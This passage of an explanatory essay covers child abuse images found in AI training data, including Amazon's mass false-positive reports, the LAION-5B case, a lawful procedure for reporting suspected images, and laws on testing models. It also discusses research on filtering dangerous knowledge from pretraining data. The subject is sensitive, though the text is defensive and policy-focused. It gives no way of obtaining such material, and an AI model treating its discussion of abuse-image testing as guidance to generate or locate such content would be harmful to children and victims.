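Developers that don't release their training data have also found abuse images in it. *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in The Star, reported that in 2025 Amazon sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected abuse images from its training data. Google and OpenAI had also reported such material. Meta said it scanned its data but didn't say whether it had found anything, and Anthropic said it had reported none. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's data was cleaner or its scan was less thorough.

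Newspapers and politicians had already mistaken the Amazon figures for evidence of large numbers of AI-generated abuse images, though Amazon had reported none. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, points out that NCMEC's form had a single "Generative AI" box for any connection to the technology.

Amazon later withdrew 99.6% of the reports because they were false positives. People had reviewed all 1,098,047 images and videos that its scan flagged, and they confirmed 4,376 as abuse material. Amazon had deliberately set a lenient threshold for flagging files. It scanned billions of files, so the scan wrongly flagged fewer than one innocent file in 1,800, but abuse material was so rare that false positives outnumbered confirmed cases by 250 to 1.

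A lenient threshold is sensible for deciding what to leave out of a training set, because losing a million innocent pictures out of billions does little harm, but it is a bad way to decide what to report without human review. Amazon also didn't say in its reports where the images came from, so NCMEC couldn't act on them. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), other sources made more than 12,000 reports of abuse material in training data in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the "handful" that an NCMEC official had described to Bloomberg.

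### How to inspect a dataset without breaking the law

The cases suggest a procedure for anyone who suspects that a dataset contains abuse images:

1. Get advice from a lawyer and a recognised body before downloading any pictures. In the US this is NCMEC, in Britain the Internet Watch Foundation and in Canada the Canadian Centre for Child Protection.
2. Work from captions, web addresses and stored fingerprints. Don't search for suspected images, open a link to check it, or save a copy as evidence.
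3. Have an authorised body or service do the hash matching, preferably with both exact and perceptual hashes.
4. Report matches promptly, with the link, the source, the date and the type of match. Never forward the image.
5. Record how many entries were removed, when, and which lists and thresholds the scan used, but keep the links themselves confidential.
6. Leave any viewing to trained staff who are legally allowed to do it, and limit how much each person sees.

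The fifth step is harder than it sounds because, as Thiel explained to Hendrix, developers keep these datasets in systems that record every change, so deleting a few thousand links would publish a list of where to find abuse images. LAION solved this by removing at least 65 million entries at once, most of them for other reasons. People with old copies can delete everything missing from the new version without learning which links were illegal.

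Reviewers need protection from lawful material as well. Birhane and colleagues blurred the offensive pictures in their paper and put them in an appendix after a blank page, so that readers could choose not to look. A team can likewise show its reviewers small, blurred pictures first. It can also give them regular breaks and the right to refuse.

### The law on research and testing

US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, but not to search for it. A company that never scans its training data therefore has nothing to report. Federal law also gives a defence to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This may help a critic who finds one image by accident, but not someone who has downloaded a dataset containing hundreds.

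Testing whether a model can produce abuse images raises a related problem, because the test itself may create some. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse material* (2025) describes an amendment to Britain's Crime and Policing Bill that would let "authorised testers" from technology companies and child-protection charities run such tests. The Bill became law on 29 April 2026, and Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June as the date the Act takes effect.

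The amendment concerns what models can generate, so a critic shouldn't treat it as permission to search a dataset. The Act also creates an offence aimed at models optimised to produce abuse images, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026).

The US has no equivalent scheme for testers. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports a Stanford proposal that Congress let companies test their models this way without fear of prosecution. Riana Pfefferkorn was still calling for hearings on the idea in January 2026, according to her Stanford HAI page.

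### What removal achieves

Removing abuse images from a dataset stops new users from downloading them, which matters to the victims whatever effect the images have on a model. But it doesn't change models already trained on them. Thiel estimated in 2023 that there were thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The Stanford study recommended that platforms stop distributing those without safeguards. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that the company Runway had removed version 1.5 from the hosting site Hugging Face, but people who already had a copy could keep using it.

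Removing abuse images from the training data would not necessarily stop a future model from producing them. According to the passage quoted by 404 Media, the images in LAION-5B probably had some influence on Stable Diffusion, but not necessarily a drastic one, because the model could combine what it had learned about children with what it had learned about sex. Researchers can't lawfully test this by retraining with and without the images, so although LAION-5B certainly linked to abuse images, how much they contributed to what the models can draw is unknown. If combination is the main cause, developers would do better to leave out either all explicit pictures or all pictures of children, as Thiel suggested.

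In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data that included documents related to biological weapons and others on data with those documents filtered out. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. This was over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could resist. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so filtering offers little protection if the model can search the web.

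Anthropic's results in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) were more modest. Filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered a model's accuracy on questions about them from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction, which is correct for accuracy above chance, but the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance.

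In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering single tokens damaged other abilities less than filtering whole documents, which is consistent with what Coalson and colleagues found with toxic text. Token filtering also worked better in larger models. In the largest, it reduced medical ability as much as cutting the computing used for training by a factor of about 7,000. Even the largest models tested were far smaller than commercial ones.

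Filtering seems better suited to removing specialised knowledge than to improving behaviour. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2025) added text from the abusive forum 4chan to a small model's pretraining data. This made the model's toxicity easier to reduce after pretraining, apparently because the model represented toxicity more distinctly. Filters can also remove material their makers meant to keep, as OpenAI's filter for DALL·E 2 did with some pictures of women.

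### Does scrutiny discourage openness?

Thiel could study LAION-5B only because LAION had published it, and expected closed models to have the same problem "to varying degrees". Amazon's 4,376 confirmed images support this. Yet LAION had to withdraw its dataset, while outsiders still can't inspect Amazon's. Hong and colleagues worry that audits like theirs may encourage developers to be more secretive, though they note that most companies were already secretive.

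Public inspection can find biased captions or missing groups of people in an open dataset, but it works badly for abuse images, which most people cannot legally look for. This weakens LAION's argument that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect and improve them. LAION-5B was public for well over a year before anyone measured the problem, and Stanford needed help from several organisations with special access. LAION could have asked those organisations for their lists of known abuse images before releasing the dataset. Thiel thinks this would have let LAION filter out every image on them.

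The case for withdrawing a dataset is very strong when it contains abuse images, because every new download may create another illegal copy. Fortune (2023) reports that the Stanford team told people with training sets based on LAION-5B to delete them or work with intermediaries to clean them. The case for withdrawal is weaker for hateful captions, because researchers can lawfully study them and developers can filter them out. For private records, a developer could remove the worst examples and limit access to the rest.

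Permanently withdrawing LAION-5B would also make it harder to find out what Stable Diffusion learned from. Re-LAION-5B is a reasonable compromise, because researchers can still use most of the data but must first give their affiliation and accept conditions. A law that required developers to scan training data for known abuse images, and protected those who scan carefully and report what they find, would apply to closed developers too and remove one reason for keeping a dataset secret.
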